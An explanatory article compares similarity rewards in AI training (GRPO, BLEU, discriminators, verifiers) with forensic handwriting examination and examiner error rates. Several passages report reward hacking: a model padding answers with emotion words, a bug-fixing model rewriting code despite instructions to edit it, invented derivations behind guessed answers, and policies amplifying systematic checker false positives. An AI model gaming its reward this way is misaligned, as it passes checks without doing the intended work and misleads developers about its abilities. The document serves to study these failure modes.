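# Rewards for resembling a reference, and what handwriting forensics shows about skilled imitation

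## Rewards for resemblance, and how handwriting is examined

A similarity reward is a score, used in training an AI system, that rises as the system's output becomes more like a reference. The reference may be a body of human writing, a model answer to a question, or whatever a second AI model has learned to classify as genuine. Because the score depends on the finished output, a system can earn it without going through the process that produced the reference. Similarly, a forger can produce a passable copy of a signature without writing it the way its owner does. Forensic document examiners, who compare disputed writing with writing of known origin, have long dealt with such imitations, and since the 1990s researchers have run blind trials in which examiners must tell genuine writing from imitation.

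### How a policy earns reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its outputs. The system being trained, called the policy, is in effect a rule for choosing an output given an input. The reward is the score an output receives, and the optimizer is the training procedure that adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In a game, the result can supply the reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a win can count as positive and a loss as negative. Nobody has a formula for how helpful an answer is or how well a story is told, so developers have to build a substitute reward for these tasks. Resemblance to a good example is an obvious candidate.

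A common optimizer for language models is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The policy writes a group of G responses to the same prompt, a checker (any person or program that judges whether a sample matches the reference) scores each one, and the optimizer works out how far each reward $r_i$ stands above or below the rest of its group. If $\mu$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread, then response $i$ gets the advantage

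$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose that four responses out of sixteen earn a 1 and the others earn a 0. The four get an advantage of about 1.7 and become more likely, while the other twelve get about −0.6 and become less likely. The formula ignores why a response earned its 1. Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude from this in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including what it accepts by mistake.

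The simplest similarity reward is a fixed formula. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts the runs of one to four words that an output shares with one or more reference texts and marks down outputs that are too short. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used BLEU directly as the reward for following instructions, and its models were competitive with models trained on a learned predictor of human preferences, so even a crude measure of resemblance can sometimes work as a reward. A looser kind of formula compares meanings instead of words. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) turns the output and reference into vectors, takes the cosine of the angle between them, and gives no reward below a set threshold. A faithful paraphrase should therefore score as well as a copy.

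A discriminator replaces the formula with a second model, which learns to tell reference examples from the policy's outputs. The policy gets a higher reward when the discriminator classifies its output as a reference example. The idea entered reinforcement learning as adversarial imitation learning, which researchers have used mostly for simulated robots. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) explain in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* that when a system simply predicts an expert's next action, its small errors compound over a run. Adversarial imitation learning is meant to avoid this by training the system to be indistinguishable from the expert over the whole run.

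Researchers have since applied the method to language models. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trains a policy against a critic that learns to tell the expert's answers from the policy's, with no separate test of correctness. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) keep such a test and multiply its result by a discriminator's estimated probability that a human wrote the output. A repair to a faulty program gets no reward unless it passes its tests, and a passing repair gets more reward if it looks like one a person would have made.

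A verifier checks whether an answer is correct, often by comparing it with a reference answer. For a mathematics problem, a program extracts the final answer, converts it to a standard form and compares it with the key. For code, the verifier runs the submitted program against a set of tests. The reward is usually 1 or 0. A correct answer needs to resemble the key only in a thin sense, since a good verifier should accept anything equivalent, however different it looks. Verifiers do not always do this. Gupta and Joshi give the example of a string-matching checker that may reject "0.5" because the key has "1/2". The opposite mistake, a false positive, matters more for the comparison with forgery. A false positive is a sample that a checker accepts as a match although it came from another source or, for a verifier, a wrong answer marked right.

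### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the designers wanted the reward to measure. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes a small, clear case. The model had to name emotions in its own words, and part of its reward depended on matching a reference. The scoring rule ignored synonyms, so adding them did not lower the score, and every further word was another chance of a match. The model's answers filled up with emotion words. The researchers then penalized answers longer than the reference, which addresses this loophole, but part of the reward still depended on matching the reference.

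Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define the term more strictly. They separate the true objective, which nobody can observe directly, from the proxy reward used in training. Hacking occurs when the optimizer shifts the policy toward outputs that raise the proxy while the true objective gets worse. Whether a behavior counts as hacking therefore depends on what the true objective includes. If a model guesses the right answer to a problem and attaches an invented derivation, that is a hack if the designers wanted sound reasoning, but not if they wanted only right answers. A verifier that reads only the last line gives the guess and a real derivation the same mark. Gupta and Joshi likewise count a correct answer that rests on flawed steps as a false positive when the intended reward covers valid reasoning.

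The bug-fixing experiment by Damani and colleagues shows the gap between result and process. They told every model to correct the faulty code and not to rewrite it from scratch. The model rewarded only for passing the tests learned to rewrite it anyway. Its programs passed the tests more often than before, so whether this counts as hacking depends, again, on whether making only a small edit was part of the goal or just a preference.

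### What an examiner does

An examiner compares questioned writing, whose origin is in doubt, with known writing, which comes from an identified person. Investigators can obtain known writing by asking the person to write out a text, according to *Forensic Handwriting Examination and Human Factors* (2021), a working group's report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). This gives the examiner the same words and letter forms as the questioned document, but the person may be tense or may deliberately write differently. Investigators can also collect letters, checks and forms from the person's ordinary life. People seldom disguise these, and a good collection shows more of the variation in the person's writing.

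Range matters because no one repeats a signature exactly. Natural variation is the difference among repetitions of the same feature by the same writer. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons*, Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) attribute this variation to handwriting being a learned movement, unlike a fingerprint, and changing with the pen, the surface, medication or mood. NIST gives the example of the capital E. A writer who forms the letter in one or two ways shows narrow variation, and one who uses three or four shows wide variation. Five or six would be surprising unless the writer was changing the letter on purpose.

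An exact copy of the reference earns the maximum under a fixed similarity score such as BLEU or cosine similarity, but it makes a handwriting examiner suspicious. Handwritten entries that fit perfectly on top of one another lack normal variation, which suggests that somebody has cut and pasted them.

The reference material can be flawed. NIST reports that documents submitted as one person's known writing quite often contain writing by several people, so the examiner first has to check the set for consistency. Address books are the typical example. There is also no agreed number of samples an examiner needs. Textbook recommendations range from 6 to 20 known signatures, and in practice the examiner decides what is enough.

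The predominant method is called ACE-V, for analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification. During analysis, the examiner studies each sample separately, with magnification, and asks whether it is an original, whether the writer produced it freely, and whether it is long and complex enough to be worth comparing. According to NIST, the examiner should ideally reject inadequate questioned writing before seeing any known writing. During comparison, the examiner places the samples side by side, records features such as letter construction, proportions, slant, spacing and the quality of the pen line, and marks each feature as similar, dissimilar or absent.

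Examiners exercise most of their judgment during evaluation. According to NIST, similarities without any differences could mean that the same person wrote both samples, that somebody copied the known writer, or that two people happen to write alike. So the examiner has to estimate how often two samples would be this similar if one person wrote both, and how often they would be if two people did. There are no firm numbers for either. NIST says that nobody has rigorously studied the statistics of these features, and Hicklin and colleagues say that the field has no generally accepted quantitative model for reaching a conclusion. The result is a trained person's degree of confidence. In the verification step, a second examiner checks that result.

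Examiners report their confidence on a scale. The five-level version, which proficiency tests commonly use and which Hicklin and colleagues adopted, runs as follows:

- the known writer wrote the questioned sample;
- the known writer probably wrote it;
- no conclusion;
- the known writer probably did not write it;
- the known writer did not write it.

Casework often uses a finer scale. Of the 86 examiners in that study, 53% normally used a nine-level scale and another 24% used a variant of it with at least seven levels. All these scales have a middle level, "inconclusive," for when the examiner declines to decide.

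### Imitation, disguise and two kinds of opinion

A simulation is one person's imitation of another's handwriting. The forger may trace a model or copy it freehand. In disguise, writers alter their own handwriting so that they can later deny having written it. Found and Rogers (2003), in *The Initial Profiling Trial of a Program to Characterize Forensic Handwriting Examiners*, also tested auto-simulation, in which people sign their own name but add features they think will make the signature look like someone else's forgery. A person might do this when signing a contract they mean to repudiate.

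Auto-simulation is the reason for keeping two questions apart. An authorship opinion is a judgment on who wrote a sample. (NIST prefers "writership", because an author may be the person who composed the words rather than the one who held the pen.) A process opinion is a judgment on whether the writing was produced naturally or by simulation or disguise. In the trial by Found and Rogers, examiners gave both opinions for every signature by choosing from seven combined answers. One answer was that there was evidence of disguise or simulation, but that no opinion was possible on whether the known writer was responsible. This is often the sensible answer. Hesitant, slowly drawn strokes may show that a signature is not natural writing, but they could come from a stranger copying the name or from its owner pretending to be a stranger copying it.

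### The correspondence and its limits

The parts of the two problems line up roughly like this:

| Handwriting | Training by similarity reward |
|---|---|
| Forger | Policy |
| Forger's practice | Optimizer's adjustments to the policy |
| Known writing | Reference corpus (the genuine examples used for comparison) or reference answer |
| Questioned writing | Output awaiting a score |
| Examiner | Checker: fixed formula, discriminator or verifier |
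| Simulation that passes as genuine | Output that earns reward without the intended process |
| Process opinion | Inspection of how the output came about, if there is any |

The largest difference is in practice and feedback. Each of the two forgers in Found and Rogers's trial had nine genuine signatures to work from. Every day for a week, each forger practiced the signature 15 times and then made 12 attempts for the test, for a total of 105 practices and 84 attempts each. The examiners gave their verdicts afterwards, too late for the forgers to use them to improve their attempts. Forgers outside the laboratory also rarely learn the verdict on an attempt in time to use it. Found and Rogers point out that even examiners mostly have no sure way of knowing whether their casework opinions were right.

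*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 responses to each, and training ran for 10,400 steps, so the model received scores on about 5.3 million outputs. It learned from these scores without needing to see the reference answers, whereas a forger works from a genuine signature and gets no verdict. A forger's failure to get past an examiner is therefore weak evidence of what an optimizer would find after millions of scored tries against the same examiner.

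Checkers used in training also behave differently from handwriting examiners. A verifier that returns only 1 or 0 cannot return "inconclusive", so it must either reward a doubtful sample or reject it. A discriminator can express doubt as a probability, but the policy receives that probability as reward. Developers also usually retrain a discriminator continuously as the policy changes. Examiners may learn from one trial to the next, but they are not continuously retrained against a forger.

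Handwriting examiners have an advantage because a pen line preserves some evidence of the movement that made it. The final answer to a mathematics problem preserves almost no evidence of how it was reached. A language model may write out its reasoning first, but the reward for DeepSeek-R1-Zero depended only on whether the reasoning was between the right markers and whether the final answer was correct. In the bug-fixing experiment, Damani and colleagues removed the reasoning before passing the program to the discriminator, so it evaluated only the finished repair.

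The analogy also fits discriminators better than verifiers. A discriminator classifies a sample as coming from the reference source or from the policy, which is close to giving an opinion on authorship. A verifier checks whether an answer is correct, and a correct answer reached by an unfamiliar route is not a forgery. Handwriting evidence is relevant to verifiers only where the designers also cared how the policy reached the answer.

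## What a similarity score pays an optimizer to do

A policy gets the highest average reward from a fixed similarity score by producing the single highest-scoring output every time, even though this does not copy the reference faithfully. If the score instead comes from a discriminator that keeps up with the policy, the policy does best by reproducing the whole reference corpus in its natural proportions.

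Let $x$ be one possible output, $p(x)$ the probability that the reference source produces it, and $q(x)$ the probability that the policy produces it. In the running example, the reference has three possible outcomes, a, b and c, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. These outcomes could be one writer's three ways of forming a capital E. All logarithms are natural.

### The best possible discriminator

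Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method of training a generator against a discriminator. They compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. The discriminator receives equal numbers of samples from the reference and the policy, and for each sample it outputs $D(x)$, its estimated probability that the sample came from the reference. Training adjusts $D$ to maximize

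$$V = \sum_x \big[\, p(x)\log D(x) + q(x)\log(1 - D(x)) \,\big].$$

A confident correct classification costs almost nothing under this formula, and a confident mistake costs a lot. If $D$ can take any value at each $x$ independently, each term of the sum has its own maximum. Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{p(x)}{D(x)} - \frac{q(x)}{1-D(x)} = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad D^*(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

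An output three times as common in the reference as in the policy gets a score of 0.75. If the policy matches the reference exactly, every output gets 0.5 and the discriminator does no better than chance.

One common way to turn $D^*$ into a reward is to take $\log D^*(x) - \log(1-D^*(x))$, which simplifies to $\log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$. This is positive for outputs that the policy produces too rarely and negative for those it produces too often. Its average over the policy's own outputs is

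$$\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = -\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p),$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another. It is never negative. For any positive number $t$, $\log t \le t-1$, with equality only at $t=1$. Putting $t = p(x)/q(x)$ into the sum shows that the average reward is at most $\sum_x p(x) - \sum_x q(x) = 0$, and that it reaches zero only when $q(x) = p(x)$ for every output. Perfect imitation is therefore the only optimum.

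Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, derived this result for policies that control simulated robots. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, proved that the best score for a language model trained to imitate a stronger one has the same form, the log ratio of teacher to student probability. Their score also contains a constant for each prompt, which GRPO removes by subtracting the group average. The original objective of Goodfellow and colleagues leads to a different measure of distance, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is also zero only when $q = p$.

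The result depends on the reward for each output changing as the policy changes. If the policy produces a, b and c with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the rewards are −0.47, 1.10 and 0.69. The optimizer then makes b and c more frequent, which lowers their rewards toward zero. If the discriminator were instead frozen at the start, a policy that always answered b would keep earning 1.10, even though it would be a worse imitation than the initial policy.

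This reward penalizes additions far more than omissions. In theory, an output that never occurs in the reference receives minus infinity. A policy that never produces c but keeps a and b in the right ratio averages −0.22, and if c made up only 1% of the reference, leaving it out would lower the average by about 0.01. The omission matters when the policy is too limited to match $p$ exactly. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) found that when experts perform a task in several distinct ways, minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ makes the policy settle on a subset of them. That can be useful in robotics, where a blend of two safe routes around an obstacle may run straight into it, but the copy is still incomplete.

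### A fixed score for each output

Suppose instead that the reward is $\log p(x)$, the log of how common the output is in the reference. This is a practical option when the reference source is another language model whose probabilities the developer can read. *Braxlines* (2021), a toolkit for training simulated robots, includes it alongside the ratio reward. A policy that copies the reference faithfully earns on average

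$$0.5\log 0.5 + 0.3\log 0.3 + 0.2\log 0.2 \approx -1.03.$$

A policy that always answers a earns $\log 0.5 \approx -0.69$, which is better. The two rewards rank three simple policies in opposite orders:

| Policy | Average of $\log p$ | Average of $\log (p/q)$ |
|---|---|---|
| a, b and c at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | −1.03 | 0 |
| a and b only, at 0.625 and 0.375 | −0.88 | −0.22 |
| always a | −0.69 | −0.69 |

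The columns differ by the policy's entropy, $-\sum_x q(x)\log q(x)$, which measures how varied its outputs are. Only the ratio reward includes this term.

The same problem affects any score $s(x)$ that depends only on the output and stays fixed during training, such as BLEU or cosine similarity to a reference answer. The average reward, $\sum_x q(x)s(x)$, is a weighted average of the scores, so it can't exceed the largest one. The optimizer therefore does best by putting all the probability on a top-scoring output. This collapse onto one output is harmless when the task is to give the correct answer to a sum, but handwriting in which every capital E was identical would look forged.

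Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that without one the policy may drift too far and exploit weaknesses in an imperfect learned reward. Let $q_0$ be the starting policy and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty, so that the optimizer maximizes the average reward minus $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q\|q_0)$. The best policy, by a formula that *Escaping the Verifier* also uses, is then

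$$q(x) \propto q_0(x)\, e^{s(x)/\lambda},$$

where $\propto$ means that the right-hand side still has to be scaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The reward distorts even a policy that starts as a perfect copy, though the penalty limits how far it collapses. Suppose $q_0$ already equals $p$ and the reward is $\log p$. With $\lambda = 1$, the best policy is proportional to $p^2$, so the share of a rises from 50% to 66% and c falls from 20% to 11%. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the share of a rises to 99.6%.

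### The same features from a different process

Even an exact match, $q = p$, is a match only in what the checker receives. Let $x$ now stand for those features alone, and let $z$ stand for the process behind them, such as the movement of a hand or the steps of a calculation. The total difference between policy and reference then splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(x,z)\,\|\,p(x,z)\big) = \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(q(x)\,\|\,p(x)\big)}_{\text{visible difference}} + \underbrace{\sum_x q(x)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|x)\big)}_{\text{hidden difference}}.$$

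Here $q(x,z)$ is the probability that the policy produces features $x$ by process $z$, and $q(z|x)$ is the probability that it used process $z$, given that it produced $x$. The terms in $p$ describe the reference in the same way. The ratio reward measures only the visible difference, so a policy can earn the maximum by reducing that difference to zero, even if the hidden difference stays large. For example, a guessed answer and the same answer properly derived differ only in the hidden process $z$.

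Ghasemipour and colleagues note a case of this in robotics. They trained policies to match how often a robot should be in each position, and point out that two different policies can put the robot in each position equally often. For example, a robot that circles a track clockwise at constant speed spends as much time at each point as one that circles it the other way.

Expert behavior also does not reveal the expert's aims. *f-IRL* (2020) observes that adversarial methods of this type do not recover the reward function behind the expert's behavior, because the discriminator eventually outputs 0.5 everywhere.

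For a language model that reasons before it answers, *Escaping the Verifier* writes the probability of an answer as a sum over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it:

$$q(x) = \sum_z q(x,z).$$

Its critic compares only the answers, so any mixture of good and bad reasoning that adds up to the right total for each answer would earn the same reward.

If each output could come from only one process, there would be no hidden difference. Handwriting examiners rely on a weaker assumption, that free writing and slow copying tend to leave different pen lines. Giving the checker more features makes some of the hidden difference visible. For instance, a developer could pass the written reasoning to the discriminator along with the answer. But the reasoning then becomes another output for the policy to imitate, and the computation that produced it stays hidden.

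### A discriminator that is wrong

A discriminator can also misjudge features that it does receive. These errors come from limited data and training, so more of both can reduce them, but the hidden difference remains even with a perfect discriminator and unlimited data.

The derivation shows where to expect errors in the discriminator's score. If neither the reference nor the policy ever produces a given output, then $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are both zero there, and $D(x)$ can take any value without affecting $V$. A real discriminator still scores that output by extrapolating from its training samples, and training has not corrected that score. If the score is high and the policy starts to produce the output, the policy earns reward for something that looks nothing like the reference. Retraining the discriminator on the policy's new outputs corrects this particular error.

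Developers also never have $p$ itself, only a finite set of demonstrations, as Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*. A sufficiently flexible discriminator could memorize that set and reject every genuine example outside it. The highest-scoring policy would then reproduce the reference corpus. Goodfellow and colleagues avoided training the discriminator to its optimum at each step, partly because doing so would overfit a finite dataset.

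A policy may still differ from the reference even when the discriminator can't tell them apart. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* explains that these methods estimate a lower bound on the divergence, and that nobody can derive a tight upper bound from a finite set of samples, so the true difference may be larger than the one the discriminator has found.

### Why a measured error rate is not a bound

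Suppose that a checker wrongly accepts 3% of bad outputs. This is close to the 3.1% false positive rate for handwriting examiners that Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, disputes. If $f$ is the false positive rate and the policy makes $n$ independent bad attempts, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1-(1-f)^n = 1 - 0.97^{50} \approx 0.78 \quad\text{for } n = 50.$$

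A 3% risk per attempt becomes a 78% risk over 50 attempts. *Hidden multiple comparisons increase forensic error rates* (Vanderplas, Carriquiry and Hofmann, 2024) describes the same effect in the examination of cut wires. A single conclusion that a tool cut a wire rests on many comparisons, and each one adds a chance of a coincidental match.

GRPO gives extra weight to a rare false positive. In a group of 16 bad responses, the chance of at least one false positive is 39%. If exactly one passes, its reward is far above the group average, so its advantage is about 3.9, compared with 1.7 when four of the 16 pass.

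The share of rewards that are false also depends on how often the policy is right. If 10% of its outputs are good and the checker passes 90% of those, then good outputs that pass make up 9% of the total. Bad outputs that pass make up 3% of the remaining 90%, or 2.7%. The false share of rewarded outputs is therefore

$$\frac{0.027}{0.027 + 0.09} \approx 0.23.$$

On harder problems, with only 1% of outputs good, the same checker would give about three-quarters of its rewards to bad ones.

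Making more attempts does not improve this share. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied models that write programs until one passes a set of tests. The accuracy of the result cannot exceed the probability that a passing program is correct, which is 77% in the example above. When they tested the passing programs much more thoroughly, those from weaker models failed more often. When they also assigned a penalty to each incorrect program that passed, the best number of attempts was often fewer than 10, even if computing was free.

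Stroebl and colleagues left the model unchanged. In training, the policy learns from each reward, so the effect of a false positive depends on whether the policy can repeat it. Gupta and Joshi call an error random if it depends only on whether the output is correct, and systematic if it depends on another property of the output, such as a keyword or format.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. At first, 10% of the policy's outputs are correct, and the check passes 90% of the correct outputs and 3% of the wrong ones. After each round, the policy is updated to produce each kind of output in the proportion found among those that passed. In one version, the check's errors are random. In the other, one kind of wrong answer always passes and every other kind always fails. The kind that passes starts as 3% of the wrong answers.

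| Rounds of training | Correct outputs, random errors | Correct outputs, one wrong kind always passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 77% | 77% |
| 2 | 99% | 75% |
| 13 | almost 100% | 48% |
| 50 | almost 100% | 2% |

An audit before training would measure the same error rates in both versions. With random errors, wrong answers pass far less often than correct ones and soon disappear. In the other version, the favored wrong answer always passes and correct answers pass only 90% of the time, so the wrong answer slowly replaces them. By the end, the checker accepts almost every wrong answer the policy produces, so the false positive rate is no longer 3%. If the checker had passed every correct answer, the policy would have reached 79% correct after one round and stayed there.

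Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out the random case for GRPO. Let $w$ be the share of wrong outputs, $\eta$ the speed of learning, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards, and $J$ the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Then the share of wrong outputs changes at the rate

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\,\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2.$$

The other quantities are positive while the policy produces both right and wrong outputs, so the sign of $J$ sets the direction of learning. If correct outputs pass more often than wrong ones, $J$ is positive and the share of wrong outputs falls toward zero; if $J$ is negative, that share rises toward one. In the example, $J = 0.90 - 0.03 = 0.87$, so random errors would slow learning without reversing it, even on the harder problems where most rewards are false. Rad and colleagues trained a small language model on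 Python problems with artificial errors in the reward and found the predicted reversal at $J = 0$.

A real test suite can work almost as well as this theory predicts. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained policies against weak tests with $J$ above zero, and the share of false positives stayed flat or fell. Close to half of the reward that the weak tests let through still went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks that the researchers could identify in advance.

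Gupta and Joshi cite a less reassuring measurement, in which a checker correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from stronger models. That comparison involved no training against the checker, but it shows that a checker's error rate depends on the outputs it judges. Across their survey, the harm from false positives depended more on whether the policy could find and reproduce them than on how common they were at the start.

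### When a similarity reward is safe in theory

For a discriminator with the ratio reward, the theory guarantees a faithful copy under these conditions:

- the discriminator reaches its optimum for the current policy before each update, and the updates are small;
- it learns from the true distribution $p$, or from enough examples to stand in for it;
- the policy is flexible enough to represent $p$, and the optimizer can find that solution.

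For tasks with many steps, Orsini and colleagues add that all runs must have the same length, since otherwise the sign of the reward alone can favor longer or shorter runs. Real training only approximates these conditions. Ma and colleagues deliberately depart from one by mixing older outputs into the discriminator's training data, because a reward based only on the latest policy can swing too sharply.

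A faithful copy is safe only if the reference is good and the features the developers compare cover everything they care about. If they care about the process, those features must be enough to identify it.

A fixed similarity score works only if every output with the highest score is acceptable, including odd ones that no person would write, because the optimizer may put all its probability on any one of them. The developers must also be content with a policy that gives the same output every time.

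In the model of Rad and colleagues, a verifier with random errors is safe if $J$ is positive and the policy sometimes produces a correct answer. The second condition is needed because the optimizer cannot amplify something that never occurs. If the errors are systematic, correct answers must pass more often than every kind of wrong answer the policy can learn to produce, so a positive average $J$ is not enough. Auditing the starting policy's outputs cannot establish that this requirement is met, because training may lead to kinds of wrong answer that were too rare to appear in the audit.

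## Error rates of examiners on natural handwriting

Two people's natural handwriting can be indistinguishable, which NIST calls a chance match. Examiners also sometimes confuse writers whose handwriting differs. Error rates on natural handwriting therefore provide a baseline for how often a checker accepts the wrong source when nobody is trying to deceive it.

### The FBI and Noblis study

The largest such measurement is the 2022 study by Hicklin and colleagues, which the FBI Laboratory ran with the research company Noblis. Eighty-six practicing examiners gave 7,196 answers on 180 comparison sets. Each set contained one questioned sample, usually about half a page, and one to five samples from a single known writer. The known writer had also written the questioned sample in 78 sets, and someone else had written it in the other 102.

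Each examiner was assigned 100 comparisons over about ten months, 44 of handwriting by the same writer and 56 of handwriting by different writers. Examiners did not know these proportions. Ten of the 100 comparisons were repeats, which tested whether examiners gave the same answer twice. The error rates exclude the second answers and are based on the remaining 6,576.

The researchers deliberately made the different-writer sets hard. They had a pool of more than 4,500 writers, which gives over 10 million possible pairs. Laypeople sorted samples into groups that looked alike, and a computer program picked out the different-writer pairs it scored as most similar. Examiners on the research team then discarded the pairs they considered easy. The team also cropped some samples to remove glaring differences. Searching a large pool for high scorers is a little like optimizing against a similarity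 score, although no writer changed anything to score higher.

The examiners answered as follows:

| Answer | Same writer | Different writers |
|---|---|---|
| Known writer wrote it | 54.0% | 3.1% |
| Probably wrote it | 34.3% | 4.8% |
| No conclusion | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| Probably did not write it | 2.1% | 47.8% |
| Did not write it | 1.1% | 29.6% |

The false positive rate is 3.1% if only definite answers count, and 7.9% if "probably wrote it" counts too. The false negative rate, for wrongly rejecting the known writer, is 1.1% for definite answers and 3.2% if "probably" answers are included. Hicklin and colleagues call only wrong definite answers "errors", because an examiner who reports a "probably" in casework must also explain its limitations. The Australasian examiners' society (ASFDE) uses the higher figures, 7.9% and 3.2%, for the same study in its *Statement on Error Rates Associated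 with Handwriting and Signature Examinations* (2023).

Anyone using these examiners as a checker with only two outcomes, accept or reject, would have to draw a line somewhere on the scale. The table above gives the consequences:

| Answers that count as acceptance | Genuine samples accepted | Other people's samples accepted |
|---|---|---|
| "Wrote it" only | 54.0% | 3.1% |
| "Probably wrote it" or stronger | 88.3% | 7.9% |
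| "No conclusion" or stronger | 96.8% | 22.6% |

So the 3.1% rate comes at the price of turning away almost half of the genuine samples.

When examiners said that the known writer wrote a sample, they were right 93.1% of the time. That figure depends on how often the known writer did write the sample, which was the case in nearly half of the sets. If it were the case in only one set in ten, examiners would be right about 66% of the time when they gave this answer.

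Examiners were more reluctant to rule a writer out than to identify one. A majority gave the definite answer "wrote it" on 45 of the 78 same-writer sets, but the definite answer "did not write it" on only 2 of the 102 different-writer sets. A few pages may not show the full range of a person's handwriting, so a difference from them is hard to interpret. In some conditions, examiners recognized the known writer more often when they had five pages of known writing instead of one, or when both samples contained the same text.

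### Where the errors fell

Ten of the different-writer sets paired the handwriting of twins. The rate of definite false positives was 8.7% on these sets and 2.5% on the others. The worst set was also from twins. Of the 48 examiners who saw it, 13 (27%) wrongly said that the known writer wrote the questioned sample, and another 19 wrongly said "probably". The researchers had cropped the date and the word "From" out of the questioned sample, which made the twins harder to tell apart.

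Errors also clustered by examiner. Eight of the 86 examiners made 61 of the 114 definite false positives, while 44 made none. The examiner with the highest rate wrongly identified the known writer on 24% of different-writer sets. This person seldom gave a qualified answer and was also among the best at recognizing genuine samples, definitely and correctly identifying 92% of them. Decisive examiners can also be accurate. Another participant gave only definite answers and made just one false positive and one false negative.

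Training explained some of the variation. Hicklin and colleagues compared the 63 examiners who had at least two years of supervised training, and had not testified before finishing it, with the other 23. When the better-trained group said "wrote it", they were right 95.2% of the time, against 89.6% for the others, and the five examiners with the highest false positive rates were all in the less-trained group. The researchers found no association between performance and years of experience. Bryan Found, an Australian examiner who began testing colleagues in the 1990s, recounts in *To err was forbidden* that the early trials showed large differences between qualified examiners, whom he had expected to make few errors and perform similarly.

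Examiners rated most of the comparisons on which they made definite false positives "easy" or "very easy". The worst set produced 23 such errors, counting repeats. Examiners called the comparison easy in 12 of these cases and very easy in 7, and nobody called it difficult. A laboratory that sent only its difficult cases to a second examiner would have missed all 23 errors.

The repeated comparisons give some evidence of whether these errors were random or systematic. Examiners made 20 definite false positives on sets that they later saw again, and they repeated 8 of them. This 40% repeat rate is far higher than their false positive rate of about 6.5% on first seeing these sets. Seven of the eight repeated errors involved twins. Twelve of the 20 errors did not recur, so a good part of the error was inconsistency.

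Different examiners shared their mistakes less often. When one examiner wrongly said "wrote it", another examiner of the same set gave the same answer 7.9% of the time and said "probably wrote it" 11.7% of the time. The 7.9% rate is more than twice the overall rate of 3.1%, so some pairs of writers were more deceptive than others. It is still low enough that a second examiner who didn't know the first opinion would catch most false positives.

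### What the study left out

The study included no signatures, no simulations and, as far as the researchers knew, no disguised writing. The writers were not told to distort their handwriting, and the examiners knew this. The examiners worked from digital images at 300 pixels per inch. The researchers offered an extra test with physical documents but abandoned it because too few examiners took part. Examiners could not ask for more known writing or consult a colleague, and nobody verified their conclusions.

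The 3.1% rate is therefore not the chance that a forgery passes. In the large Australian trials that Found and Doug Rogers ran, which ASFDE summarizes, examiners made errors on 16.7% of simulations, but on only 0.96% of samples written naturally by someone other than the known writer and 0.12% of those written naturally by the known writer. Both rates for natural writing are lower than those Hicklin and colleagues found, probably partly because Hicklin and colleagues searched for look-alikes.

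Error rates in other studies of handwritten text fall between and above these figures. Crot and Marquis (2024), in *A comparative review of error rates in forensic handwriting examination*, found expert error rates from 0.32% to 5.85%, with an average of 2.84%. The reviewed studies differ in material, answer scale and time allowed, so the average does not estimate any one quantity.

### Proficiency tests

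Laboratories also measure their examiners with proficiency tests, which accreditation normally requires. An outside provider sends the same questioned and known samples to many laboratories and compares their answers with the expected result. One commercial provider, Collaborative Testing Services, covers many forensic disciplines. According to its *Summary Report Access Guide*, participants can pass a test to a colleague for technical review before submitting it, and can read a public summary report afterwards. EPTIS (2025), a database of such schemes, lists a signature test from the Australian company Forensic Foundations International. Participants receive high-resolution photographs of questioned and reference signatures, and the test also covers how they weigh alternative explanations and report their results.

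ASFDE cites an error rate of 1.27% for Australia in proficiency tests between 2005 and 2017, from work by Wilson-Wilde, Romano and Smith. This figure combines handwriting with signatures, so it is not directly comparable with the rates for handwritten text alone.

A rate like this may not match casework for several reasons. Examiners normally know they are taking a test and may take more care. Two kinds of test would come closer to measuring everyday performance. In what NIST calls a "blind case", the examiner believes the test is a real case. In a "blind declared" scheme, examiners know that somebody will slip test cases into their ordinary work, but not which ones they are. If a colleague reviews the work before submission, the result describes the laboratory's procedure rather than one person's skill.

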